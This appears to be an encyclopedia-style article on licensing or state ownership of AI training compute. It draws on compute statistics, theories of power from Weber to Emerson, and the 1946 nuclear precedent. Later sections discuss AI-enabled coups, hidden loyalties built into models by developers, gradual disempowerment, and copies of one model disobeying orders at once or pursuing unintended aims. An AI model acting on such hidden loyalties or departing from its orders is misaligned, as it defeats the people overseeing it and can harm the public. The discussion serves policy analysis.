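# Concentrating control over large AI training compute through licensing or state ownership

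## What large training compute is and who controls it today

Under concentrated control of AI training compute, only a licensed operator, a state or an international body may run the computing clusters that train the largest AI models. Private companies now own most of these clusters and decide what runs on them. Proposals for changing this range from permits for large training runs to public ownership and a single multinational laboratory. Each would create a compute authority, a national or international body in charge of large training compute. This authority would still depend on suppliers, who provide the chips, chipmaking machines, minerals and power for new clusters, and on operators, the people and firms who run the existing ones. The main question about all these proposals is how far that dependence would limit the authority.

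### From arithmetic to machines

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, which engineers call weights. Training sets these numbers: a computer works through a large body of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights again and again until the model's outputs improve. Every adjustment is ordinary arithmetic, and the total number of operations over the whole process is the model's training compute. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The total depends on how many weights the model has, how much data the developer feeds it and how often the developer reuses that data, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain. Their paper makes the general case for governing AI through its hardware. (Five of its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, one of the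 companies that such governance would bind.)

An AI chip is a processor built for this kind of arithmetic. A cluster is a group of chips that work as a single system, usually inside one large data centre, because chips that are far apart lose time sending results to each other. Chips differ a lot in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a chip made by the American company Nvidia. They divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, and most public figures on compute come from it.

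It helps to work through one conversion. Take a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on chips rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about what an H100 does with 16-bit numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume 40% use:

- Each chip really does 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.
- A day has 86,400 seconds, so each chip does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day.
- The run therefore takes 10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹), or about 2.9 million chip-days.

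That is about 29,000 chips for 100 days. The same run could use 290,000 chips for ten days or 2,900 chips for nearly three years, so limiting the size of a cluster does not by itself limit the size of a run. A developer could use fewer chips by training on 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast.

Buying 29,000 chips is a big purchase for one company, but this run needs only about 0.15% of the world's stock. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). An authority that wanted to rule out every unlicensed run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have to account for nearly all the chips in existence. If the threshold stays the same, the task gets harder each year, because world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing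 capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A higher threshold makes the task easier. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 290,000 chips for 100 days, roughly the whole of Colossus 1, a very large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee.

### Four properties that make compute governable

Sastry and colleagues compare compute with data, algorithms and trained models, which are all information that anyone with a copy can share. Computing hardware is different because governments can detect it, count it and keep people from using it, and because its supply chain is concentrated.

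Detection works because large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. OpenAI's computers drew on 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At the same ratio of power to chips, the run in the example would need about 32 megawatts, enough for about 25,000 homes. A power company would notice a customer that large, but it is less clear whether a government could tell that customer from an ordinary data centre.

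A chip is a physical object in one place, so whoever holds it can keep others from using it. Price already excludes most people. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) puts the cost of an AI chip at tens of thousands of dollars, so the chips for the example run would cost at least several hundred million dollars.

The compute used in a training run is simple to calculate in principle from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they run. Outsiders find it harder to count compute. Epoch AI can only estimate that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because it does not know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and other uses. An inspector with a right to see the company's records could presumably make a much better estimate, so how accurately compute can be counted depends partly on the law.

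A handful of firms dominate chip design, chip manufacturing and the production of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. New producers cannot enter quickly. CNAS (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of compute because additional factories take years to build. Anyone who controls the few existing producers therefore has leverage, and an authority that wanted new clusters would need those producers' cooperation.

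Sastry and colleagues argue that the four properties together could help governments see who is developing what, steer compute towards some uses and away from others, and enforce prohibitions. The authors disagree about which of these powers governments should use.

Smuggling gives some idea of how well the properties hold up in practice. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers still brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The top of that range is more than five times the bottom, so people outside the trade know the number only roughly. The median is about 3% of the world's stock, but more than twenty times what the example run needs. Exclusion therefore seems to keep a rival's share small without keeping it below the amount needed for one large run.

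### Who holds the clusters

There are separate answers for where the chips are, who owns them and who trains models on them.

Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and domestic production data. The American share is rising. It was roughly 60 to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024 and 72% in 2025, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, which uses the same data. It reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report. China received 18% of the chips by number, but they were slower.

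These figures understate what Chinese companies can use, because the companies can also rent chips in other countries over the internet. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that, including rented and smuggled chips, they have about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. The central estimate is a little over an eighth of the world's total. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that renting supplies about two-fifths of China's compute, and in November 2026 the US government issued a rule to cap it. Sites inside China are smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia where the Chinese company Huawei owns chips worth 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre. If the whole site worked as one cluster, it could still finish the example run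 in about five weeks.

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) say in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States and China together control about 90% of the compute behind the most advanced models, compared with their combined 82% of compute by location. One reason for the difference may be that American companies also build data centres abroad. "Ownership" is used slightly loosely here because, as Epoch AI points out, outside investors own part of some data centres, and others serve as collateral for loans. A state that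 took title to a cluster would therefore sometimes have to deal with the company's partners and lenders as well.

The companies that train the best-known models often don't own the compute they use. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the five American developers with the most compute at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
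|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX, its parent |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest, sometimes from competitors. Google supplies Anthropic and also trains rival models. In 2026, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from xAI for up to $15 billion a year. The company that decides what to train is therefore often not the one that could switch off the machines, and an authority would need to know which of them it was trying to control.

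An authority would also need to know what the chips were doing. The five developers in the table used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, between two-fifths and half of the compute in operation. About 20 million had been sold, but many were still waiting to be installed. The rest of the operating compute went to smaller developers, systems that choose advertisements and posts, and other customers. Even leading laboratories use only part of their compute for training. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and training and answering users' requests, and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. Because the same chips can do all of this work, there is no separate stock of training machines for an authority to take over. Seizing a large cluster would also mean taking over or interrupting a commercial service.

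### Four instruments of control

A licence to buy chips, such as a US export licence, applies at the point of sale. The government can refuse a sale without knowing what the buyer plans to do, which makes this type of licence relatively easy to administer. However, it does not cover chips the buyer already has, and a firm that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them.

Under a licence to train, a developer could own or rent any number of chips but would need permission for each training run above some number of FLOP. This is closer to what most people worry about, but it is harder to enforce. The authority must use reports, inspections or locks built into the chips to find out what a data centre is being used for, when that data centre may also be serving millions of customers.

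An authority that owns computing clusters has the right to decide who uses them. Today, a government that wanted to own them would have to deal mainly with the cloud companies. Taking every cluster that Amazon, Microsoft and Google own would still not give it OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, staff or methods. It would also need operators to keep the clusters running.

A government with enough voting shares in OpenAI or Anthropic could direct what the company trains, but it would gain rental contracts for compute and hardly any chips. With enough voting shares in Google or Meta, it would control both the training and the chips, along with Google's search engine or Meta's social networks. According to Miller's *The chip war's next battleground*, Anthropic listed its shares publicly in November 2026 at a value of more than $1 trillion. A majority bought at that price would cost over $500 billion.

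### Reasons for and against

Supporters of concentration usually give safety as their first reason. If a training run might produce a model that does great harm, an authority that controls the machines can stop it before the model exists, whereas a finished model is easy to copy and very hard to recall. Another reason is security. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that advanced models now matter in cyber conflict and that a state which relies on foreign-controlled ones is exposed. A government that accepts this has a motive to control the machines itself. A third reason is public benefit, since an authority could reserve compute for work that companies neglect, including independent checks on the companies' own claims, which universities often lack the machines to carry out.

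A single operator would leave customers and researchers with no alternative, and no rival could undercut its prices or expose its mistakes. The more serious objection is that it could abuse its power, and Sastry and colleagues themselves list the centralisation of power among the risks of governing compute. Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that the danger to people's rights is greatest when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can obtain an effective review. He is writing about private technology companies, but a public monopoly over large training compute would meet the first two conditions by design. The danger would then depend on how open its decisions were and whether a court or anyone else could overturn them.

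## Why a monopoly of force is never complete, and whether automation changes that

Governments already claim a monopoly much like the one a compute authority would want. The German sociologist Max Weber defined the state in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) as a community that "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory, and much later writing on the state starts from this definition. Other people can still use force as far as the state permits it, so a licensed security guard leaves the monopoly intact. But the claim has to succeed, and a government has no monopoly if nobody seeks its permission to use force.

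Both licensing and state ownership of compute would involve claiming a monopoly in this sense, and the claim would fail if people carried out large training runs without permission and nobody stopped them.

### What a ruler needs besides weapons

Weber thought that to stay in power, rulers need a general belief in their right to rule, a staff that obeys, and control of the material goods that administration and force require. Rulers give their staff pay and social honour, and Weber thought the fear of losing these ultimately tied officials to the ruler, so a ruler has to keep providing them.

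Weber then distinguished an association of "estates", whose staff own the means they work with, from a bureaucratic state, whose officials own none of the equipment they use. In an association of estates, for example, a lord has to share power with a vassal who brings his own soldiers. Modern states began, on his account, when monarchs took the means of war, administration and finance away from people who had held them in their own right.

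Control of AI compute today is closer to Max Weber's system of estates, in which a ruler's staff owned the resources they used to govern. If a government licensed training runs, it would be ruling through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which would still own their machines. Seizing the clusters would be closer to what Weber's monarchs did when they took those resources from their staff. Weber thought this left the staff with no competing power of their own, which seems too strong for people with rare skills. An engineer who owns no chips can still resign, and so can a whole company, as the chemical firm DuPont did in 1946 when it gave up running the US government's plutonium works at Hanford.

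### Power, violence and withdrawn obedience

In *On Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) argued that Weber and most other writers had confused power with violence. She defined power as the human ability to act in concert. It belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group holds together, so a person "in power" is someone whom others have empowered to act for them. Power therefore requires numbers, but people can use violence without them up to a point, because implements such as guns and tanks multiply one person's strength.

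Arendt's main evidence is that many revolutions have succeeded even though governments have always had far better weapons than their citizens. She argues that this superiority lasts only while soldiers and police are willing to use their weapons for the government. Once they refuse, the weapons can end up in the rebels' hands, as happened within a few hours in the Hungarian revolution. A less violent example is France in 1968, when student protests shook the state and President de Gaulle travelled to Germany to see his generals. He got their support by making concessions. Arendt points out that he would never have had to leave Paris if he could simply have ordered them to help.

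The same reasoning applies to very brutal rule. Arendt concludes that no government has ever rested on violence alone. Even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. Slaves outnumbered their owners, and Arendt attributes the owners' rule to their organised solidarity rather than to better weapons.

Arendt thought that violence can destroy power in a direct clash, so her argument doesn't imply that tyrants always lose. Gandhi's campaign succeeded against Britain, but she expected that it would have ended in massacre against Stalin's Russia or Hitler's Germany. However, she argued that violence can't create power. A conqueror who has crushed a population still has to find local collaborators to run the country. A ruler who relies on terror ends up attacking his own supporters, and Arendt suspected that Stalin's officials abandoned his methods because they saw the country heading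 for paralysis.

Arendt's two claims have different consequences for a compute authority. Soldiers could certainly seize a data centre, and the staff could do little to stop them. It is much less certain that soldiers could force the staff to carry out a successful training run. Threats work well when the person giving an order can see at once whether someone has obeyed it. They probably work less well in research, where a reluctant engineer can make slow progress and blame the difficulty of the problem.

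Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, turned a similar idea into a method for resisting governments. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) he listed the sources of a ruler's power: authority, people who cooperate, their skills and knowledge, habits and beliefs that favour obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish. All of these, including the ability to punish, come from people who could stop providing them. Sharp concluded that a population can take away a ruler's power through organised refusal to cooperate, and he catalogued 198 methods for doing so. The sources of power he listed apply fairly well to compute, since operators have the skills and knowledge and suppliers provide most of the material resources.

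Sharp was more hopeful than Arendt about peaceful resistance to repression. He argued that violence against disciplined, peaceful resisters can backfire by turning bystanders and the government's own soldiers against it. Arendt thought this depended on which government they faced. She believed Britain had good reasons for restraint in India, and that a government without such reasons could go on killing.

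### Why a monopoly can change hands without ending

The theories so far are about rulers who lose control because people stop cooperating. Norbert Elias, a German sociologist, described how a monopoly can survive while the ruler loses control of it.

In Elias's account, as summarised in Elwell's *Norbert Elias*, feudal lords of roughly equal strength competed for land, and the winners took the losers' resources, which made them stronger in the next contest. The losers became dependants of a shrinking number of winners, until one ruler controlled both armed force and taxation. He could not use all that alone, so he employed people to collect the taxes, run the army and keep the records. As the monopoly grew, it needed more of these people, and they became more specialised. Eventually the ruler depended on them almost as much as they depended on him, and they could claim a larger share of the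 proceeds. Elias thought this process turned a private monopoly into a public one, and he saw the passage from absolute monarchy to democracy as the main case.

A permanent administration also changes what people fight about. Before it exists, a rival may hope to break up the monopoly. Once it exists, according to Elias in *O procesu civilizace* (the Czech edition of his main work), people fight over who commands the apparatus, where its staff come from and how its burdens and benefits are shared. Rivals for power in France, for example, generally wanted to control the treasury rather than abolish it.

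Arendt expected a hollow government to fall suddenly, at the first serious test, whereas Elias expected a slow transfer of power in which the institutions survive and the monopoly keeps working. His account suggests that a national laboratory or an international agency controlling compute could last for decades while its engineers, contractors and main suppliers gradually took over its decisions.

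The analogy calls for some caution. Elias built his theory on several centuries of European history, and there may not be that much time with AI. Elwell also notes that Elias specified no limits to the movement towards wider sharing, though he accepted that it can reverse for a while. A compute cluster also needs far fewer functionaries than a tax system, which needs a great many clerks spread across a country. Sharing control with all those clerks brings in much of society. If control of a compute monopoly passed from a minister to a few hundred engineers and executives, it would have spread in Elias's sense without becoming very public.

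### Emerson's rule, with one supplier and then three

Elias explains why dependence grows, but he has no way to compare the dependence of the two sides. Richard Emerson, an American sociologist, proposed one. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, began by objecting to phrases like "X has power". X may dominate Y and defer to Z, so the phrase is empty until someone adds over whom. Power, for Emerson, is a property of a relation. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and it equals B's dependence on A:

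- Pab = Dba (A's power over B equals B's dependence on A)
- Pba = Dab (B's power over A equals A's dependence on B)

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something A can provide and falls with how easily B could get it elsewhere, after allowing for the cost of switching. A's power advantage over B is B's dependence on A minus A's dependence on B.

Anthony Giddens, a British sociologist, later defended a similar idea, which he called the "dialectic of control". In *Central Problems in Social Theory* (1979), he argued that people in a subordinate position always have some resources with which to influence those above them. He made this nearly true by definition, since he held that someone who could not act differently in any respect would no longer be an agent. Under Emerson's rule, however, the weaker side can have no power at all, because the stronger side's dependence on it falls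 to zero if the stronger side can get everything it wants elsewhere. This difference matters once machines can do the weaker side's work.

Emerson developed his theory mainly from research on small groups, though he meant it to apply more widely, and he never discussed computers. Two more recent works are more relevant to compute. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) classify interactions between governments and AI companies by who acts and whether the action strengthens or weakens the other side. They point out that a government can cut a company off from the electricity grid, restrict its semiconductors or require it to use state-run data centres, while a company can refuse to comply with an order, keep the design of its models secret or threaten to move abroad. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs treat unequal access to hardware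 as one source of power over other people. Applying Emerson's rule to a compute authority is a further step that requires some invented numbers, because he gave only the direction of each effect and left the exact formula to experiment.

Suppose a national authority wants 300,000 new chips a year and has only one possible supplier. Each side's dependence on the other can be estimated by scoring the importance of its goal from 0 to 10, then multiplying by the share of that goal it could not meet elsewhere. The authority's need for chips scores 10 and it has no alternative supplier, so its dependence is 10 × 1 = 10. The authority's orders score 6 for the supplier, which could sell half of those chips to other customers, so its dependence is 6 × 0.5 = 3. The supplier therefore has an advantage of 7, although the authority has the law and the police on its side.

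Now suppose three suppliers each provide 100,000 chips, and the authority's orders make up the same share of each one's business as before. If one supplier refuses to sell, the other two can raise their output to replace 75,000 of the missing chips. The authority is short by 25,000, a twelfth of its plan, so its dependence on any one supplier is 10 × 1/12, or about 0.8. Each supplier's dependence on the authority is still 3. The advantage has moved to the authority without any change in either side's wealth or arms.

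| Case | Authority's dependence | Supplier's dependence | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier refuses, no others exist | 10 | 3 | Supplier, by 7 |
| One of three suppliers refuses | 0.8 | 3 | Authority, by 2.2 |
| All three refuse together | 10 | 3 | Suppliers, by 7 |

The last row shows why counting suppliers isn't enough. Three firms that agree to act together are as strong as one, and they don't need to agree if all three rely on the same firm further up the supply chain. The real market is closer to the first row than to the second. Nvidia's chips made up 83% of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, according to Stead and Hobbs. A government that paid two new firms to design chips would still depend on TSMC if both had TSMC make the chips.

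Emerson also asked what the weaker side in an unequal relation can do about it, and his scheme gives four answers. In the one-supplier case, the authority could:

- want fewer chips, for example by accepting a lower limit on its own growth;
- find or create other suppliers;
- give the supplier something it comes to value and can't get elsewhere, such as official status;
- cut the supplier off from its other customers, so that it needs the authority more.

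An export ban can have this last effect if it removes enough foreign buyers. A compute authority that became the only lawful buyer of large quantities of chips would have the same effect almost automatically. In the example, the supplier's dependence would rise from 3 to 6, but the authority would still be the weaker side.

The weaker side can also leave the balance of power as it is and change its own values until the other side's demands no longer hurt. Emerson called this "cost reduction". For example, an authority's officials might come to believe that whatever is good for their chip supplier is good for the country, and the supplier would then rarely have to threaten anyone.

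The theory is hard to test because power in Emerson's sense is a potential, which exists even when nobody uses it. Ten years without a dispute between an authority and its supplier could mean that the supplier was weak, or that officials had learned never to ask for anything the supplier would refuse. Telling these apart requires looking at how easily the authority could buy elsewhere.

### Suppliers can stop growth, operators can stop the machines

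A chipmaker's refusal has quite different effects from a refusal by data centre staff, but Emerson's rule treats everyone an authority depends on in the same way.

When a supplier stops selling chips to an authority, the authority's existing clusters keep running, but its compute stops growing. This matters a great deal when the world total is growing quickly. Suppose an authority held half of the world's compute and received no new chips for a year, while world capacity grew 3.3-fold as usual. Its share would fall to about 15%, a severe loss for a national authority with rivals abroad. An authority that controlled all the large clusters in the world would have no rival to fall behind, so the same refusal would only stop growth everywhere, which the authority might even welcome.

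Operators can disrupt systems that are already running. They schedule training runs, repair faults and hold the passwords, so a strike could interrupt a run within hours and cut off the users of any models on the same machines. Very small refusals can have large effects in a tightly connected system. Arendt mentions a New York subway train whose doors failed. The passengers refused when staff asked them to get off, and the line stopped for four hours, affecting more than 50,000 people.

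An authority could probably replace its operators more easily than its chip supplier. A new chip factory may take years to build, whereas a government could in principle bring in engineers from another company or the army within weeks. How well those engineers did would depend on how much of the work the previous team had written down. Operators can, however, put pressure on the authority faster than the supplier can.

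Some companies could stop an authority from both adding new clusters and running its existing ones. Google designs its own chips and runs clusters, so an authority that relied on it for new hardware and staff could lose both in a single dispute. Power companies have similar leverage because they supply electricity to new clusters and can cut it off from existing ones, which is why Singh and Reuel count the grid among a government's strongest holds over AI companies. A government that owned both the grid and the clusters would avoid this dependence, but an international body with clusters in a member state would still depend on that state's grid.

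The theories and these two kinds of dependence lead to three ways in which control over compute could fail. The first is withholding, in which a supplier or operator openly refuses to provide what the authority needs. The second, capture, is harder to notice because the chips still arrive and the machines still run, but the people on whom the authority depends have come to direct its decisions. Elias described this as a long process, and Emerson's cost reduction suggests how it might happen without any bribe or threat.

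Breakout happens when someone outside the authority's control acquires large training compute or finds a way to get the same capability with less. This needs no cooperation from the authority's suppliers or staff, so the authority would lose its monopoly even if it had loyal engineers and plenty of chips. Weber's definition covers this case because it requires a state to claim its monopoly of legitimate force "successfully."

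A remedy for one of these failures can make another more likely. The authority in the example was much stronger with three suppliers than with one, but the extra suppliers also mean more factories and warehouses from which chips can disappear, and more firms that know how to make them for somebody else. Giving the only supplier a seat on the authority's board makes it less likely to refuse to supply chips but more likely to capture the authority. An authority that drives away every independent company to prevent breakout has fewer people who could replace its own operators if they walk out. Designers of such an authority would have to decide which failure they feared most, and a country worried about a foreign rival would choose differently from a world body worried about a dangerous model.

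Delegation can also leave a monopoly of force incomplete. Under Weber's definition, a state can permit others to use force, and some of those others have become very strong. Singh and Reuel note that by the nineteenth century the British East India Company, a trading firm, had a private army and collected taxes. A compute authority that let one company run all its clusters might find it just as hard to withdraw that permission.

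### Evidence from civil resistance

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) provides the most systematic evidence on whether people can defeat a government by refusing to cooperate. It covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, including only those that sought to remove a government, expel an occupier or gain independence for a territory. A campaign counted as nonviolent if it relied mainly on methods such as strikes, boycotts and protests, and as a success if its full aim was met and it clearly contributed to that outcome.

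Chenoweth and Stephan found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. They attribute the difference mainly to participation. Far more people can join a boycott than a guerrilla army, and a large, varied crowd is more likely to include relatives and friends of soldiers and officials. Campaigns did much better when members of the security forces changed sides or refused orders. This is close to what Arendt and Sharp would expect and is strong evidence against the view that weapons alone decide who rules.

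It also shows that refusal often fails. Nearly half of the nonviolent campaigns in the data did not get what they wanted. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that about 65% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34% after 2010. The success rate of violent campaigns also fell, to about 8%. She said the likely reasons included smaller campaigns, heavier reliance on street protests than on strikes, and governments that had learned to watch and divide their opponents. Governments probably became better at preventing people from using their leverage, since rulers' dependence on ordinary people can hardly have halved in twenty years.

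Organisers choose their methods, and they may choose peaceful ones where the government is already weak or reluctant to shoot. Some of the gap between the 53% and 26% success rates would then reflect the opponents rather than the methods. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to allow for this with statistical controls for factors such as the type of regime, but researchers can't assign campaigns to countries at random, so some bias may remain.

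Other critics dispute Sharp's theory itself. Brian Martin, an Australian social scientist sympathetic to nonviolent action, argued in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989) that Sharp divides society too simply into rulers and subjects. Much obedience comes from structures such as markets and bureaucracies, in which most people are both. A worker who refuses an order may lose a home and health care even if no ruler decided to punish them. As Arendt pointed out about Stalin, some governments are also willing to kill as many people as it takes. In both cases rulers do depend on people's obedience, but people can't use that dependence because each of them would suffer severely for refusing alone.

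It is doubtful how much of this applies to compute. Civil resistance relies on large numbers of people, while a compute authority would depend on a few firms and a fairly small number of specialists. A small group can agree to refuse more easily, but its members are also easier to arrest, buy off or win over one at a time. The specialists' reasons for refusing may also have nothing to do with the public's. Chip engineers who stop work for higher pay withhold their labor just as much as those who stop because they think a training run is dangerous.

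### The objection that machines can replace the people

All these theories assume that rulers need people. Arendt wrote that only robot soldiers, which would remove that need, could reverse the usual superiority of power over violence, because they might let one man with a push button destroy anyone he pleased. *Reflections on Violence* (Arendt, 1969), an essay version of the same argument, cites a forecast that such soldiers would make human ones obsolete "within a very few years". That forecast was wrong by decades at least, which is a reason for some caution about newer forecasts but doesn't affect whether the reasoning is right.

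Emerson's rule leads to the same conclusion. A ruler depends on soldiers because he wants their service and can't get it elsewhere. If he can buy machines that do the same job, he depends on the soldiers less, and their power over him falls by the same amount. The objection therefore follows from the relational theory rather than refuting it. Giddens's version escapes the objection only on a technicality, because people whom a ruler has replaced are no longer his subordinates, and Giddens's theory identifies no resource they could use.

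*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Past coups needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse or warn others. Advanced AI could do much of their work. The paper identifies three main dangers: leaders could deploy AI systems loyal only to themselves, developers could build hidden loyalties into systems that others then use, and small groups could keep the most capable systems for their own use. A compute authority would have something very close to that exclusive access by law.

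*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose power without anyone planning it, as companies and governments replace them with AI one task at a time because it is cheaper or better. States have listened to their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that states would listen less as this need declined. Losing power in one area would also make it harder to resist losing it in others. For example, people with less money also have less political influence.

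In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) takes the argument furthest, though he presents his scenario as a tail risk, an unlikely but terrible outcome. Countries have needed large, productive populations to be rich and to win wars, but he argues that with human-level AI and capable robots they no longer would. Elites would then have a reason to undo public education and other twentieth-century reforms, and no reason to pay a basic income to people whose jobs had disappeared. Carvalho notes that industrial countries built their welfare states to head off revolution, and they would lose that motive if a revolution could not succeed.

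His essay also describes dependence in the other direction. As AI became an input to most other work, the companies that provided it could cut a country off, with an effect equivalent to a national strike. Whoever owns the systems would then have the same power to refuse that operators have. A compute authority would inherit that power and could refuse service to a city, a political party or a foreign state, which would have little to withhold in return.

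### What dependence would remain

The objection is strongest when automation is complete. The authority would depend on people until machines could do every task that the rest of the work requires. If AI systems could do 90% of the work of running a cluster, the authority's dependence on its engineers would drop from 10 to 1 by the simple scoring used earlier. But that assumes that losing the last tenth of the work reduces the result by only a tenth. If that tenth includes replacing failed power equipment or deciding whether a strange result is an error, the whole cluster may stop without it. The few people who can still do those jobs would then be as hard to do without as the larger staff had been, and each of them would have more power than before.

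People can also still refuse while the replacement is under way. Somebody must build the automated army or ministry, test it and connect it to real weapons and records. For most of that time, the soldiers and officials it is meant to replace still hold their posts and have an obvious reason to object. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that people rarely object to a change that arrives one useful tool at a time. A bureaucracy could therefore lose its ability to refuse before refusing ever seemed necessary.

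A ruler who replaces his soldiers with AI no longer has to please them, but he now needs chips, power and spare parts. The supply of chips is far more concentrated than the supply of soldiers ever was, so automation would move his dependence from many citizens to a few firms and countries, at least until he could also automate the factories. This new dependence would do little to protect the citizens, because a chipmaker in Taiwan has its own reasons for selling or refusing to sell, and a ruler with a few years' stock of working chips could ignore it for some time anyway.

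A ruler who automates his army also depends on the people who make the AI. The hidden loyalties that worry Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar endanger him as well as the public. If he can't inspect a system's training, he has to trust the engineers who can. He may have replaced a thousand officers who could betray him with twenty engineers who could do the same. Stead and Hobbs point to the 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War as a warning of what is to come, and it began before any government had automated its army.

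The ruler would also depend on the systems themselves. *The Weakening of Power Through Violence*, a commentary from the Hannah Arendt Center, adds a condition to Arendt's exception, which is that the robot soldiers would have to be perfectly obedient. An army of machines that follows nearly all its orders is still dangerous to its owner, particularly if all of them run the same model. Human soldiers tend to disobey for different reasons and at different times, so the rest of the army can usually deal with them, but copies of one model could all disobey at once. No finite number of tests can prove that a system will obey an order nobody has given before.

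But this shouldn't be counted as a new check on tyranny. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd often do so because they sympathise with it, and the crowd gains the power that the ruler loses. An AI system that departs from its orders may have misunderstood them or may be pursuing an aim that nobody intended. The ruler would lose control, but the public might gain nothing. Emerson's theory doesn't fully cover this case. It gives power to whichever party the other depends on, and assumes that this party is a person or group with wants of its own. A ruler who can't find anything that a system wants or would fear to lose has no power over it in Emerson's sense, even if he can switch it off.

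A compute authority's own engineers would probably lose their power to refuse before its chipmakers did. Running a cluster mostly involves software, scheduling and finding faults, which AI systems could plausibly take over early, and the authority would have the most compute for running those systems. Making chips takes factories, rare machines and minerals from many countries, which better scheduling can't replace. But the engineers are the people best placed to notice a dangerous or illegal training run and stop it the same day, while chipmakers could only prevent the authority from building its next cluster.

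## State ownership of nuclear material after 1946

In 1946 the United States tried to create two monopolies over nuclear material, one international and one domestic. The international one never came into being. The domestic one, the Atomic Energy Commission, owned all the country's fissionable material (plutonium and enriched uranium) for almost eighteen years. People who propose a compute authority cite the 1946 precedent more than any other, often with the international plan in mind. The commission is at least as useful a case, because it had to buy ore and find people to run its plants, and other countries built bombs during its monopoly.

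### The Acheson–Lilienthal plan

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues' *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) set out the international plan. Five consultants to the State Department wrote it in about seven weeks. It is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee that asked for it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants. The other consultants were Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and one executive each from Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company.

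The consultants unanimously rejected their starting point, the usual proposal at the time that nations renounce the bomb and inspectors check that they kept their word. A reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium, so an inspector who found a working reactor would still have to find out what its owner meant to do with the plutonium. A single uranium separation plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. The consultants doubted that good scientists would take such a dreary job, and thought that inspectors who did no research would soon fail to recognise new methods of making bomb material. Each country would also have a reason to cheat if it suspected its neighbours were cheating.

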